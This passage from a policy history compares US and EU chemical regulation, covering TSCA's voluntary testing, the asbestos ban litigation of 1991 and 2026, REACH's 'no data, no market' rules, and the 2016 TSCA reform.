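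Sponsors proposed new tests for fewer than 10% of the required data items. For another 50 to 60% they relied on existing studies, and for the rest they used estimates from similar chemicals or computer models. The rules allowed this. It spared laboratory animals and brought out studies that companies had never published, which supplied about a third of the data. But EPA, Environmental Defense or both asked for more tests or information on 83% of the submissions they reviewed.

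Nobody sponsored 265 of the chemicals. EPA's Charles Auer and the American Chemistry Council's Michael Walls told Black that one reason was that some American manufacturers would pay for tests only if foreign competitors selling the same chemical shared the cost. A test rule solves this because it binds every producer and importer. In December 2000 EPA proposed one for 37 chemicals, based on exposure rather than evidence of toxicity. The final rule did not come until March 2006 and covered only 17, one of which EPA later dropped. The threat of test rules, which backed the voluntary programme, was therefore weak, and the long delay let companies see that.

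Opinions of the results varied. EPA claimed "outstanding progress" in a status report. The American Chemistry Council said the programme was finished and had provided complete data on more than 2,200 chemicals. Denison, who counted 959 chemicals with final submissions, gave industry a D and EPA a C-minus. His organisation had helped set up the programme and criticised many of the submissions, so his grades are not neutral, but the counts behind them are detailed and easy to check.

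By those counts, the Challenge produced basic data on several times as many chemicals in nine years as section 4 had in thirty, although much of the data was estimated. The programme did not make testing routine, however. Another 574 chemicals passed the million-pound mark after it began, and companies sponsored only 231 of them under an industry-run follow-up scheme. EPA found no public hazard data for 58% of 286 chemicals that had first reached high volumes in 2002, a worse result than for the original list.

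In September 2007, EPA posted its first 101 completed hazard summaries. It planned to combine them with exposure information to decide which chemicals needed attention.

### The advantage of being old

Reviewing only new chemicals gives companies a reason to keep using old ones. Suppose a company makes a cleaning fluid with an untested solvent from the inventory, and its chemists develop a replacement that would bring in an extra $200,000. EPA wants the replacement tested, which would cost $250,000, Auer's estimate for a new chemical. The company would lose $50,000 by switching, so it keeps the old solvent and tests neither, even though the replacement might be safer. If both solvents needed the same tests, the company would pay $250,000 either way and would switch for the extra $200,000.

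Stricter review of new chemicals increases the advantage of old ones if the rules for old ones stay the same. Senator Spong's authorisation requirement would have caught more of the dangerous new chemicals, but it would also have made the 62,000 already in use harder to compete with. An AI law that exempted models already on the market would likewise favour them over new models.

The incentive is clear in theory, but its size is harder to establish. By 1994 companies had withdrawn their notices for 974 new chemicals, about 4% of those reviewed, after EPA said it planned to require tests or controls. Customers presumably went on using the chemicals they already used. That was a loss if the abandoned chemical was safer than the old one and a gain if it was more dangerous, as the benzidine dyes probably were. GAO's figures do not separate the two cases.

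About 20,000 new chemicals had joined the inventory by 2006, so the bias did not keep them all off the market. But EPA officials told GAO in 1994 that only about 2,000 of the first 10,000 had become commercially significant. Old chemicals' exemption from review may have helped keep that number low, along with the ordinary difficulty of selling a new product.

GAO proposed tightening the rules for existing chemicals rather than loosening them for new ones. In 1994 it suggested deadlines for reviewing existing chemicals, and in 2005 it suggested letting EPA require tests once a chemical's production reached a certain volume. Senators Frank Lautenberg and James Jeffords put the second idea into a bill that year. The American Chemistry Council opposed it, saying that EPA already had the authority, and Congress did not make it easier for EPA to order tests until 2016.

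## The asbestos ban and the courts, 1989 to 2026

EPA had stronger evidence against asbestos than against almost any other chemical on the inventory. Asbestos is a mineral fibre that resists fire and most solvents, and manufacturers put it in insulation, cement, roofing and brake linings. Breathing the dust can cause lung cancer, mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining of the lungs) and asbestosis, a disabling lung disease. EPA made asbestos the test case for section 6 of TSCA, which lets it restrict or ban existing chemicals, and in 1989 it banned nearly all asbestos products. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban two years later.

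### Ten years to issue a rule

EPA announced in October 1979 that it was considering rules on asbestos. Members of Congress later cited the ten years that followed as proof that TSCA demanded too much analysis. The legal scholar Rachel Rothschild read EPA's internal papers in the National Archives and concluded in *Unreasonable Risk* (2023) that politics and procedure had taken up nearly seven of those years.

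From 1981 to 1983, President Reagan's first appointees at EPA tried to negotiate a voluntary phase-out with the asbestos industry. Their successors drafted two rules that together would have banned nearly all uses of asbestos, and in 1984 sent them to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. A 1981 executive order required OMB to review major rules. The review was supposed to take 60 days, but OMB held the rules for nearly two years. The Asbestos Information Association, which represented manufacturers, and the Canadian embassy lobbied OMB against the ban.

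OMB wanted sector regulation and read TSCA as a gap-filling law that required EPA to refer a chemical to OSHA if workplace rules could deal with the risk. The Act left referral to EPA's discretion, but EPA gave in and announced in February 1985 that it would refer asbestos to OSHA. Representative John Dingell was already investigating OMB's conduct, and pressure from Congress made both agencies back down. EPA published a single proposed rule in January 1986.

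The two agencies had also argued about how to count the benefits. OMB suggested discounting future lives saved at 10% a year. At that rate, a death prevented 30 years from now would count as about 0.06 of a death prevented today, compared with about 0.41 at 3%, the rate EPA eventually used. Asbestos diseases take decades to appear, so the choice of rate could decide whether a ban looked worthwhile. OMB also wanted separate costs and benefits for each of about 30 uses, and warned that replacing asbestos in brakes might cause more road deaths than the cancer deaths it prevented. EPA's toxics office preferred to judge asbestos as a whole, because a person's exposures from different products add up. Its staff objected on principle to putting a dollar value on a life.

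TSCA then required hearings. Twenty-five groups testified, EPA officials answered questions through nine days of cross-examination, and almost three years passed before EPA finished revising the rule. The final version, issued in July 1989, banned products in three stages:

- August 1990: flooring, roofing felt, clothing, pipeline wrap, flat and corrugated sheet, and any new use of asbestos
- August 1993: most brakes and other friction products
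- August 1996: replacement brakes, cement pipe, shingles, coatings and other remaining products

EPA exempted a few uses, such as rocket engines, for which it knew of no good substitute. It estimated that the rule would save 202 lives over 13 years, or 148 after discounting, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

### The reasoning in *Corrosion Proof Fittings*

Asbestos companies challenged the rule in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and won in October 1991. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, Smith (1991) wrote for a unanimous three-judge panel. He accepted that asbestos was dangerous and upheld EPA's decision to use TSCA instead of leaving the problem to OSHA and the consumer and mining regulators, none of which could deal with every stage of the product's life. But he objected that EPA had not examined certain alternatives.

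Courts normally uphold an agency's rule unless it is arbitrary, but TSCA required them to strike down a rule that lacked "substantial evidence" in the record as a whole, meaning evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate for the conclusion. EPA did not have to show that its view was the most likely one, but it could not substitute its own opinion for missing evidence.

Section 6 also required EPA to protect people adequately "using the least burdensome requirements". It listed the available measures, from a total ban through limits on particular uses to warning labels and notices to customers. Smith read the list as ranked by burden, with a ban the most burdensome. In his reading, EPA could justify a ban only by starting with the least burdensome measure, working out the costs and benefits of each, and showing that nothing short of a ban would reduce the risk to an acceptable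 level. EPA had compared only the existing rules with a ban, and the five versions of the ban it considered differed only in their dates. It had not studied the measures in between because it believed that no exposure to asbestos was free of risk, but Smith replied that Congress had not required zero risk.

Suppose a ban would save ten lives for $200 million, and dust controls would save eight of the same ten for $20 million. The ban costs $20 million per life saved compared with doing nothing. Compared with the dust controls, it saves two more lives for another $180 million, or $90 million each. EPA's method gave only the first kind of figure, and Smith wanted the second.

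Smith's reading of the list is questionable, because the power to prohibit a particular commercial use comes after labels and record-keeping, although it is a heavier burden than either. But the phrase "least burdensome" supports his main point even if the order means nothing, and the senator who sponsored the phrase explained it in much the same way in 1976.

A harder question was how well the milder measures would work in practice. EPA argued that contractors seldom complied with OSHA's limits. Smith held that an agency must assume the government will make reasonable efforts to enforce its own rules, and that the remedy for poor enforcement is to improve it. That may be sound law, but if employers ignore dust limits, a ban will save more lives than a calculation that assumes reasonable enforcement shows.

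EPA had also declined to assess the dangers of substitutes, even those it knew could cause cancer. "[A] death is a death," Smith wrote, whether it comes from asbestos or from its replacement. The court did not require EPA to seek out and test every substitute, but once a challenger produced credible evidence that one was dangerous, EPA had to compare its dangers with those of asbestos.

This objection led the court to reject the ban on brakes and other friction products, which accounted for nearly three-quarters of the expected benefits. Most new cars already had asbestos-free disc brakes, and Smith thought the ban on asbestos in new cars looked reasonable. But older cars had brake systems designed around asbestos, and a study that EPA had commissioned from mechanical engineers left it unclear whether asbestos-free replacement parts would be safe.

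For products with no substitute, EPA relied on exemptions. A company could apply to keep using asbestos if nobody invented a replacement in time. Smith rejected this because the company would have to persuade EPA to grant the exemption, whereas the Act required EPA to justify the ban.

EPA overstated the ban's benefits by discounting each life saved from the date of exposure rather than the date of illness, decades later. It also understated them by leaving out lives saved after 2000, and then cited those uncounted lives as a further reason for the ban. Smith wrote that unquantified benefits can decide a close case but cannot be a "trump card" that justifies any cost.

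His last major complaint was about procedure. After the hearings closed, EPA began estimating some workers' exposure from studies of similar jobs. For gaskets, this change raised the number of lives the ban was expected to save from 6.68 to 32.24, and the companies never had a chance to question it.

### What the pipe ban would have cost

Smith took these figures from EPA's own analysis, which covered 13 years:

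| Product | Lives saved | Cost | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 million | $6–8 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Cement pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |

Cities used asbestos-cement pipe for water mains and sewers because it was strong and did not corrode. If banning it saved three lives, the ban would cost $43 million to $76 million per life saved. To bring that down to $8 million, the top of the range for gaskets, EPA would have needed to show that the ban would save 16 to 28 lives.

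EPA's estimate of three lives saved was itself in doubt. Pipe makers argued that EPA had overstated how long workers were exposed, and EPA largely conceded the point. It kept its total anyway, arguing that it had probably understated exposure elsewhere. Judge Smith rejected this reasoning because EPA had not measured the understatement.

The replacements for asbestos pipe were ductile iron and PVC, a plastic made from vinyl chloride. EPA admitted that making PVC might carry as high a lifetime cancer risk as making asbestos pipe, and that iron pipe might cause a similar number of cancers. In a separate proceeding, it had estimated that PVC plants caused up to 20 deaths a year. Smith compared this with the pipe ban, which would save about a quarter of a life a year. The comparison is unfair to EPA, because the estimate covered PVC plants in general and the ban would have added only some extra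 production. But EPA had not estimated the deaths from that extra production, so nobody could tell whether banning asbestos pipe would save lives on balance.

Even without the doubts about substitutes, the pipe ban would have been hard to defend. Smith noted that roughly one American a year dies from swallowing a toothpick. Over 13 years, he wrote, those deaths would be more than twice the number that the bans on pipe, shingles and roof coatings would prevent.

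### What survived

The court sent the rule back to EPA but upheld the ban on products that nobody was making, importing or processing when EPA issued the rule on 12 July 1989, and on uses that nobody had yet invented. The companies had argued that EPA could not weigh the costs and benefits of a product that did not exist. Smith answered that the Act covered chemicals that "will present" a risk as well as those that already did.

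EPA then asked about products that were on sale in July 1989 but had left the market by the time of the decision because the first stage of the ban had taken effect. The judges replied that the surviving part of the ban did not cover these products. A manufacturer that had stopped selling a product to obey the ban could therefore resume, but one that had given up asbestos flooring before July 1989 could not. As with the original inventory, what a company could sell depended on what was on the market on a particular date.

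### Why EPA did not try again

EPA told Congress in 1992 that the asbestos ban was "not a dead issue", but it never reissued the rule. In 1994 its officials told GAO that they would probably not attempt comprehensive bans or restrictions under section 6 again. EPA did not try again to ban an existing chemical under that section before Congress amended the Act in 2016.

EPA officials and environmental groups blamed the statute, with good reason. Even excellent evidence of hazard did not meet EPA's burden of proof under the 1976 Act, which also required it to weigh costs, hold hearings with cross-examination and choose the least burdensome measure. If EPA had considered four measures short of a ban for each of about 30 uses, it would have had to estimate 120 sets of costs and benefits for asbestos alone, and often only the companies had the data. The product stayed on sale while any estimate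 was missing.

The court made that burden heavier than it had to be. In 1976 the House committee responsible for the bill said that EPA did not need a formal cost-benefit analysis, because nobody can put a price on many of the benefits. Smith acknowledged that Congress had not demanded an exhaustive analysis, but his test came close to requiring one for every measure. But any careful court might have objected to EPA's 13-year limit, its late change of method and its neglect of substitutes.

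Rothschild puts most of the blame on EPA and the White House. She argues that OMB caused much of the delay and that EPA then weakened its own case by leaving out benefits it could have counted. Drafts from 1984 put the risk from asbestos in city air at 1 in 100,000. About 70% of 250 million Americans lived in urban areas, which implies some 1,750 deaths, compared with the 2,279 that EPA had calculated for workers. EPA left out those deaths, along with asbestosis, some other cancers and many maintenance workers, and it put no dollar value on the lives it did count. She concludes that a full count would have shown that the benefits exceeded the costs.

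Her evidence about the delay is strong, because the internal papers record who held up the rules and why. Her claim about the benefits is persuasive for the ban as a whole, because dividing EPA's total cost by its own count of lives saved gives only about $2 million to $5 million per life. The claim is weaker for individual products, which the court judged separately. Some of the 1,750 urban deaths would also have come from asbestos already in buildings, which a ban on new products does not remove. The bans on pipe and shingles would probably have failed in court even with a much better count of lives saved.

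Smith had indicated that a ban on asbestos in new-car brakes might survive if EPA examined the alternatives first. OMB had warned EPA about both the product-by-product analysis and the safety of substitute brakes by March 1985, more than four years before the final rule. The statute made a total ban difficult and the court made it more so, but neither prevented EPA from proposing a narrower one. Rothschild attributes EPA's failure to do so mainly to politics, though she acknowledges that by then OSHA had tightened its limits and companies were giving up asbestos voluntarily, so a ban would have saved fewer lives.

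### The 2024 ban on chrysotile

Chrysotile is the only form of asbestos that American companies still import and use, as the workers' compensation lawyer Jon Gelman (2026), in *Asbestos at the Fifth Circuit*, notes. In March 2024, eight years after Congress removed the least burdensome requirement, EPA banned its remaining commercial uses:

- diaphragms in chlor-alkali plants, which make chlorine and caustic soda from salt water
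- sheet gaskets, used to seal joints in chemical plants
- brake blocks on oil rigs
- replacement brakes for vehicles
- other gaskets

The deadlines range from months to years, depending on the use. EPA began reconsidering the rule in 2025 but abandoned the effort that July.

Opponents on both sides filed petitions in several courts, and a judicial panel sent all the petitions to the Fifth Circuit. Chemical industry associations wanted the court to strike down the parts of the rule affecting chlor-alkali and chemical production. They argued that less drastic measures were available and that EPA should have referred workplace exposure to OSHA (Gelman, 2025, *Asbestos Ban Under Fire*). OMB had made the same argument about OSHA in 1985. The associations also cited the 1991 decision, although Congress had since deleted the words that much of it relied on.

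The United Steelworkers complained that EPA had given interim protection to workers in titanium dioxide plants but not to other chemical workers who handle asbestos gaskets. Public health groups, doctors and two firefighters' unions argued that EPA should have banned other types and uses of asbestos as well.

The industry's case shrank before the hearing. Olin, a chemical company that has used asbestos to make chlorine, withdrew in May 2026 to focus on asking EPA for a two-year extension, according to Bloomberg Law's *Olin Drops Lawsuit Opposing EPA’s Chrysotile Asbestos Rule*. The American Chemistry Council's court filing, *2026 ACC Withdrawal of Issues* (2026), records that the associations dropped their challenge to EPA's risk evaluation. They kept their other arguments and continued to defend parts of the rule against the groups that wanted a stricter one.

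At the hearing on 1 June 2026, the judges asked almost entirely about standing, the requirement that whoever brings a case must show an injury that the court can remedy. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Seeks Standing Evidence in EPA's Asbestos Case* (2026) quotes Judge Edith Brown Clement telling the lawyers, "We need some standing." The judges, not EPA, had raised the issue a few days earlier, and after the hearing they asked for written arguments on it.

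The court dismissed every petition on 19 November. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, Engelhardt (2026) held for the panel that challengers must support their standing with specific evidence and argue it properly in their opening briefs. The industry associations had given standing one sentence and a citation, without identifying a member that the rule would harm. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) explains why the other challengers failed. The Steelworkers described thousands of exposed workers but did not name one. The firefighters submitted their evidence on time, including federal data showing that firefighters get mesothelioma at twice the rate of the general population, but the judges considered their added risk from the gaps in the rule too speculative.

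If Olin had stayed in the case, the court would probably have had to consider the industry's arguments, because a company that a rule directly regulates can usually show an injury easily. Showing injury is harder for people whom a rule fails to protect, who may have to show that a particular person faces imminent harm from a substance whose effects take decades to appear.

The 2024 rule is the first asbestos ban under TSCA to survive a challenge in an appeals court, but the judges did not decide whether EPA's evidence was good enough. In September another panel of the same court had vacated the methylene chloride rule on the merits, and Engelhardt declined to discuss what that decision might mean for future cases. The ban also leaves in place the asbestos already in homes, schools and workplaces, which EPA is considering separately.

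## Europe's rule that chemicals without safety data cannot be sold

Under TSCA, EPA had to build the case against asbestos, and companies could keep selling it in the meantime. The European Union reversed this default in June 2007, when REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) came into force. A company that wants to make or import a chemical in Europe must first register it and supply safety data. Europe had previously treated new and existing chemicals differently, as the United States did, and required tests only on those not already on sale in 1981. REACH covers both, whereas TSCA, passed in 1976, left 62,000 existing chemicals on sale without review.

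The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), the text of REACH, makes manufacturers, importers and users responsible for ensuring that their substances do not harm people or the environment. It invokes the precautionary principle, under which authorities may act against a possible serious harm before the science is certain. Article 5, titled "No data, no market", contains the basic prohibition on selling chemicals without safety data.

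### Registration

A company must register any substance that it makes or imports in quantities of one tonne or more a year. It sends the registration to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) in Helsinki, and the data it must supply increase with the tonnage:

| Amount per company per year | What the company must supply |
|---|---|
| 1 tonne or more | Physical properties and basic toxicity data, including an Ames test |
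| 10 tonnes or more | Also short-term animal studies and a chemical safety report |
| 100 tonnes or more | Also proposals for longer studies, such as 90 days of repeated dosing |
| 1,000 tonnes or more | Also proposals for the most demanding studies, including further work on reproduction |

For the two highest bands, the company proposes the extra tests and ECHA decides whether the company should run them, to avoid needless animal testing. The company can sell the chemical in the meantime, so "no data, no market" is only partly true of the most expensive studies.

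Old chemicals also kept a small advantage. A company that makes less than ten tonnes of an old chemical a year has to report only the chemical's physical and chemical properties, unless there are signs that it is dangerous. Polymers, which include most plastics, are exempt, although companies may have to register the smaller molecules they are made from. Medicines and food additives come under other laws. Chemicals that a company uses only for research and development are exempt for five years, which ECHA can extend.

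When a company's output reaches the next threshold, the company must immediately tell ECHA what further information it needs. TSCA had no such rule. The factory additive described earlier, whose sales grew from five tonnes to 500 without a new review, would have crossed two thresholds under REACH.

Tonnage is a rough substitute for exposure. Five tonnes of a solvent sprayed indoors may expose more people than 500 tonnes inside sealed pipes. The threshold also applies to each company separately, so ten importers bringing in 900 kilograms each could put nine tonnes on the market without registering any. But a regulator can check tonnage from sales and customs records, while estimating exposure requires a study.

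Companies that make the same substance normally file its hazard data together. One of them, the lead registrant, submits the study summaries with the others' agreement, and each company then files its own identity, volumes and uses. Three companies that need a €300,000 study, for example, can pay €100,000 each. A company may file hazard data separately if joint filing would cost too much or reveal trade secrets, or if it disagrees with the lead registrant's choice of studies, but it must explain why. Importers must register too, which deals with American manufacturers' complaint that foreign competitors would benefit from the voluntary testing programme of 1998 without paying.

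Requiring all this at once would have emptied the shops, so REACH let sales of old chemicals continue until one of three deadlines, provided that the company had signed up in 2008:

- 30 November 2010: chemicals at 1,000 tonnes or more, and some of the most dangerous at lower volumes
- 31 May 2013: chemicals at 100 tonnes or more
- 31 May 2018: chemicals at one tonne or more

By the last deadline, 13,620 companies had registered 21,551 substances in nearly 90,000 registrations, according to CHEManager's *Last REACH Registration Period Completed*. Much of the work involved the lowest-volume substances, which were due in 2018. ECHA's *REACH 2018 registration statistics* (2018) lists 10,708 substances in the registrations completed for that deadline alone. By comparison, EPA had got about 200 existing chemicals tested under section 4 in thirty years. This somewhat overstates REACH's advantage,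 because many registrations rely on old studies or estimates instead of new tests, but the difference in scale is still very large.

### Who has to prove what after registration

When a company registers a chemical, ECHA checks that the dossier is complete but does not approve the chemical. The company can then sell it. In 2025 the agency issued 13,600 positive decisions and 151 negative ones, according to ECHA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Staff checked about a third of the dossiers manually. The negative decisions went to companies that had left out data or not paid the fee.

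The three later stages of REACH divide the burden of proof differently:

| Stage | Who must supply the evidence | Default outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The company | No sale |
| Evaluation | ECHA or a national authority identifies a gap or concern, and the company supplies the missing data | Sales continue |
| Authorisation | The company that wants to go on using a listed chemical | Use stops on a set date, unless the company applied in time |
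| Restriction | A national authority or ECHA | Sales continue |

Evaluation is mainly a check on quality. ECHA compares selected dossiers with the legal requirements, and national authorities investigate individual substances that may be dangerous. If a company ignores a demand for data, ECHA reports the company to national inspectors.

Authorisation applies to substances of very high concern, such as those that cause cancer or those that persist in the environment and build up in living things. ECHA first puts a substance on a candidate list, which had 251 entries at the end of 2025. The Commission can then move it to a second list, and after a set date nobody may use it without permission. An applicant must show that it adequately controls the risk, or that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

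Restriction works more like the American system. A member state, or ECHA at the Commission's request, argues in a dossier that a chemical poses an unacceptable risk across the EU. One expert committee reviews the risk and another reviews the costs and benefits, and then the Commission proposes limits or a ban. Companies can keep selling the chemical until the new rule applies.

The difference matters for chromium(VI) compounds, which manufacturers use for hard-wearing metal coatings and which can cause lung cancer. ECHA received about 230 applications for authorisation from 2021 to 2025, nearly 90% of them for chromium(VI), according to a summary by the consultancy CIRS Group, *ECHA releases five year operation report on REACH and CLP regulations*. After a ruling by the European Court of Justice, users began to apply individually, and a severe backlog built up. An applicant that filed in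 time can keep using the chemical while it waits, so the backlog weakened the default that authorisation was meant to create. At the Commission's request, ECHA then proposed restricting certain chromium(VI) compounds. It submitted the proposal in April 2025, and its committees were still reviewing it at the end of the year. A restriction could set the same conditions for every user, but it puts the burden of proof back on the authorities.

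### How makers and users exchange information

To judge a chemical's risk, a manufacturer has to know how its customers use the chemical. REACH calls these customers, such as paint makers, garages and cleaning firms, downstream users. If a hazardous chemical needs a chemical safety report, the manufacturer must describe the conditions that keep exposure at a safe level for each use it supports. The manufacturer attaches this description, called an exposure scenario, to the safety data sheet, the document on hazards and precautions that it sends to business customers.

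The solvent from the hazard quotient example has a reference safe level of 20 milligrams per cubic metre of air. Suppose a manufacturer makes 200 tonnes of it a year and registers it for one use, degreasing metal parts. The manufacturer calculates that someone who degreases for four hours a day under an extraction hood breathes air containing an average of 10 milligrams per cubic metre over the shift. The quotient is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5, so the exposure scenario specifies a hood and a maximum of four hours a day.

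A machine shop buys the solvent. Its workers degrease for eight hours, twice as long as in the scenario, but they dilute the solvent to half strength. If exposure is proportional to both time and concentration, average exposure is 10 × 2 × ½ = 10, the same as in the scenario. ECHA's *How downstream users can handle exposure scenarios* (2016) calls this scaling. The shop can carry on, but it should record its reasoning in case an inspector asks.

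A renovation firm wants to use the same solvent to strip bathtubs. In a small bathroom the exposure is 80 and the quotient is 4, and the manufacturer's scenario does not cover this use. The firm can ask the manufacturer to add it, but must then give enough detail for an assessment, such as the room's size and how long the job takes. *Title V Downstream Users* (2011) gives the manufacturer a month from the request, or until its next delivery if that is later.

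The manufacturer might find that a strong fan brings the exposure down to 10 and the quotient to 0.5. It could then support the use and send the firm a new scenario that requires the fan. But it might refuse if it decides that contractors will not reliably carry fans from job to job. If it refuses on health grounds, it must give the firm and ECHA its reasons in writing, and list the use in its registration as one it advises against.

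The firm may still go ahead after a refusal. ECHA lists its other options:

- change the way it works to match the existing scenario
- switch to a safer product or method
- find a supplier that covers bathtubs
- write its own chemical safety report

A firm that writes its own report must show that it controls the risk adequately and must notify ECHA before it starts. Some companies prefer this because they do not want a supplier to know how they use a chemical.

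However, a firm that uses less than a tonne a year does not have to write the report, though it must still control the risk and tell ECHA that it is relying on the exemption. A bathtub business might use 600 kilograms a year, so the user with the most dangerous working conditions in this example can avoid a written assessment. But making small contractors write toxicology reports would probably not work, which is a good reason to leave them to workplace regulators. Workplace and environmental rules still apply alongside REACH, and where two requirements differ, a company generally has to follow the stricter one.

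TSCA had no comparable exchange. REACH gives the user a reason to describe an unusual use and gives the maker a deadline for replying. The EU has since required makers of general-purpose AI models to inform the developers who build on those models. The weakness of REACH's exchange is that it depends on every company in the chain to read the data sheets and act on them. CIRS Group reports that inspectors found many data sheets that broke the rules, and that ECHA wants to make the tools for this exchange clearer and easier to use.

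### Incomplete dossiers

Between 2009 and 2025, ECHA checked 16,100 registration dossiers, 23.5% of those it had received, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* (2026). From 2021 to 2025, it checked over 10,000 dossiers and issued 1,198 decisions that required 6,693 further pieces of information.

The 12% figure understates the share of dossiers that were deficient, because one check usually covers several companies' dossiers for the same substance. In 2025, 190 full checks covered about 1,170 dossiers. If that ratio held for all five years, ECHA made about 1,600 checks, and roughly three-quarters of them led to a demand for more data. This is a rough estimate, and ECHA does not choose all its cases at random, so the rate for unchecked dossiers could be lower. Still, it suggests that many registered chemicals lack the data the law requires.

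REACH gives companies a stronger reason to submit a dossier than to make it good, which helps explain the gaps. A company gets access to the market by filing a complete dossier. After that, a better study costs money and may show that the chemical is harmful. Most dossiers have never had a compliance check, and the chemical normally stays on sale during one. Creager found a similar incentive among American companies that avoided the Ames test.

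ECHA can identify missing data and demand it without first proving that the chemical may be dangerous, a requirement that blocked EPA. In 2025, it closed its follow-up on 180 earlier decisions. But in its announcement of the five-year report, which Certifico (2026) reprinted, ECHA acknowledges that data quality is still a problem and that companies are slow to update their registrations.

Imports are another weak point. In an enforcement project of 2,603 checks across 29 countries, one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration, according to the Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026). Inspectors also found that 16% of the restricted substances they checked did not comply with the rules. Parcels that foreign sellers post directly to consumers are especially hard to inspect.

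### Slow restrictions

The Commission has adopted 11 restrictions since 2022 and has six more in the final stages, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026). That is faster than EPA, which restricted five existing chemicals or groups between 1976 and 2006, but the total is small compared with the number of registered substances. HEJSupport, a campaign group, complains in *Progress in Chemicals Management Must Be Matched by Faster Action* that many planned restrictions are late. But ECHA's own figures also show a bottleneck. Its committees delivered no opinions on restrictions in 2025 because they were busy with chromium(VI) and PFAS.

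PFAS are a family of thousands of very persistent chemicals used in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing and electronics. Five European countries proposed restricting the whole family in January 2023, and almost three years later the committees had not finished evaluating the proposal. The committees are short of members, and ECHA has warned that their workload is becoming unsustainable. A single rule on PFAS could cover more substances than all the smaller restrictions together, and it would stop companies from replacing one banned PFAS with a close relative. A count of completed restrictions does not reflect that difference in scope.

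Critics also complain that REACH mostly assesses one substance at a time, although the quotients of several pollutants in a river can add up just as those of one solvent from several sources do. Some chemists want regulators to apply a "mixture allocation factor" that would leave room for other pollutants (The Brussels Times, *EU urged to tackle 'invisible' chemical risks with new regulatory factor*, 2026). With a factor of five, the highest acceptable quotient for one substance would drop from 1 to 0.2. The drawback is that regulators would also tighten limits on chemicals that rarely occur together.

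### Cost, small firms and animals

In 2003 the Commission forecast that REACH would cost the chemical industry about €2.3 billion in testing and registration over 11 years. Divided among the 21,551 substances that companies eventually registered, the forecast comes to about €107,000 each, less than half of Auer's $250,000 estimate for the data EPA would want on a new chemical. The Commission also suggested that health benefits might reach €50 billion over 30 years, an illustrative figure based on assumptions about how much disease chemicals cause.

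The burden on small firms can also be much heavier than an average suggests. A €50,000 dossier adds €10 to the price of each kilogram if a company sells five tonnes, but five cents if it sells 1,000 tonnes. Large companies have filed 86% of registrations, according to ChemistryViews' *REACH Registration Statistics*. That might be because the cost keeps small firms out, or just because large firms make most chemicals. REACH reduces the burden with lighter data requirements at low volumes, shared studies and lower fees for small companies. ECHA has to verify that companies claiming the lower fees are small, and it made 408 such decisions in 2025. Companies registered 362 new chemicals that year, about the same as in earlier years, which suggests that the cost has not stopped innovation. However, nobody can count the chemicals that companies gave up on before registering.

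Animal welfare groups object that a law requiring toxicity data will inevitably lead to more animal experiments. REACH allows these only as a last resort. Companies must share existing animal studies and, wherever possible, use cell tests, computer models or results from similar chemicals. Such estimates are cheaper and spare animals, but they can miss a harm that a study would have found, so using them conflicts to some extent with the demand for better dossiers. EPA had the same difficulty when it predicted toxicity from molecular structure. ECHA is developing better models, and the Commission is working on a plan to phase out animal testing of chemicals, but a new method has to be reliable before it can replace a long-term study.

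### The abandoned revision

The Commission announced in October 2020 that it would revise REACH. It wanted to improve dossiers, simplify authorisation and restriction, and tighten control of imports. By 2025 the plans also included digital safety data sheets and the registration of certain polymers, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU Commission unveils new action plan for the chemicals industry*.

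The Commission never issued the proposal. On 26 September 2025 the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, rejected a first version. In October Jessika Roswall, the environment commissioner, told ministers she had no timetable, and in November a senior official was still aiming for early 2026. On 27 April 2026 Roswall told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not issue a proposal. The National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reports her explanation that companies needed legal certainty and that this was the wrong time to reopen the law.

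European chemical companies face high energy costs and competition from foreign producers, some of which ignore EU rules. The Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* reports that their trade associations welcomed the decision. It also cites a count by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, of 93 meetings between commissioners and industry and 14 with civil society groups. The count shows who had access to the Commission, but not whether the meetings affected its decision. The argument about certainty has some force for a company planning a new plant, but it does not explain why the Commission dropped the measures on imports, which would mostly have helped European producers against competitors that break the rules.

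The Commission now plans to strengthen enforcement and make smaller changes through comitology, a procedure in which it amends technical rules with a committee of national representatives. It can update the data requirements that way because they are in annexes to the law. The exemption for polymers is in the main text, so removing it would require new legislation.

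## The 2016 reform of American chemical law

Congress amended TSCA in June 2016, nine years after REACH came into force. The chemical industry had opposed Senator Frank Lautenberg's bill in 2005, but it supported the 2016 law, the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act. The Act reversed the default for new chemicals, so a company cannot make one until EPA has reached a finding on its risk. EPA must now also review existing chemicals, though they can still be sold during the review.

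### Why industry came to support reform

Bergeson and Engler think state laws did more than anything else to make companies want a single national law, and they are probably right. Since 1986 California had required warnings on products containing chemicals known to cause cancer or reproductive harm. In 2008 it passed "green chemistry" laws based largely on REACH, and Washington State began listing chemicals of high concern for children. Other states added restrictions and disclosure rules, so a company selling one product nationwide could face several sets of requirements.

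Pressure for reform grew as South Korea, China and other countries adopted laws modelled on REACH, and TSCA came to look substandard by comparison. American exporters already had to produce safety data for those markets, which presumably made a stricter law at home less frightening. Public confidence in TSCA had also been falling since the 1991 asbestos ruling, because people doubted that EPA could ban anything if it could not ban asbestos.

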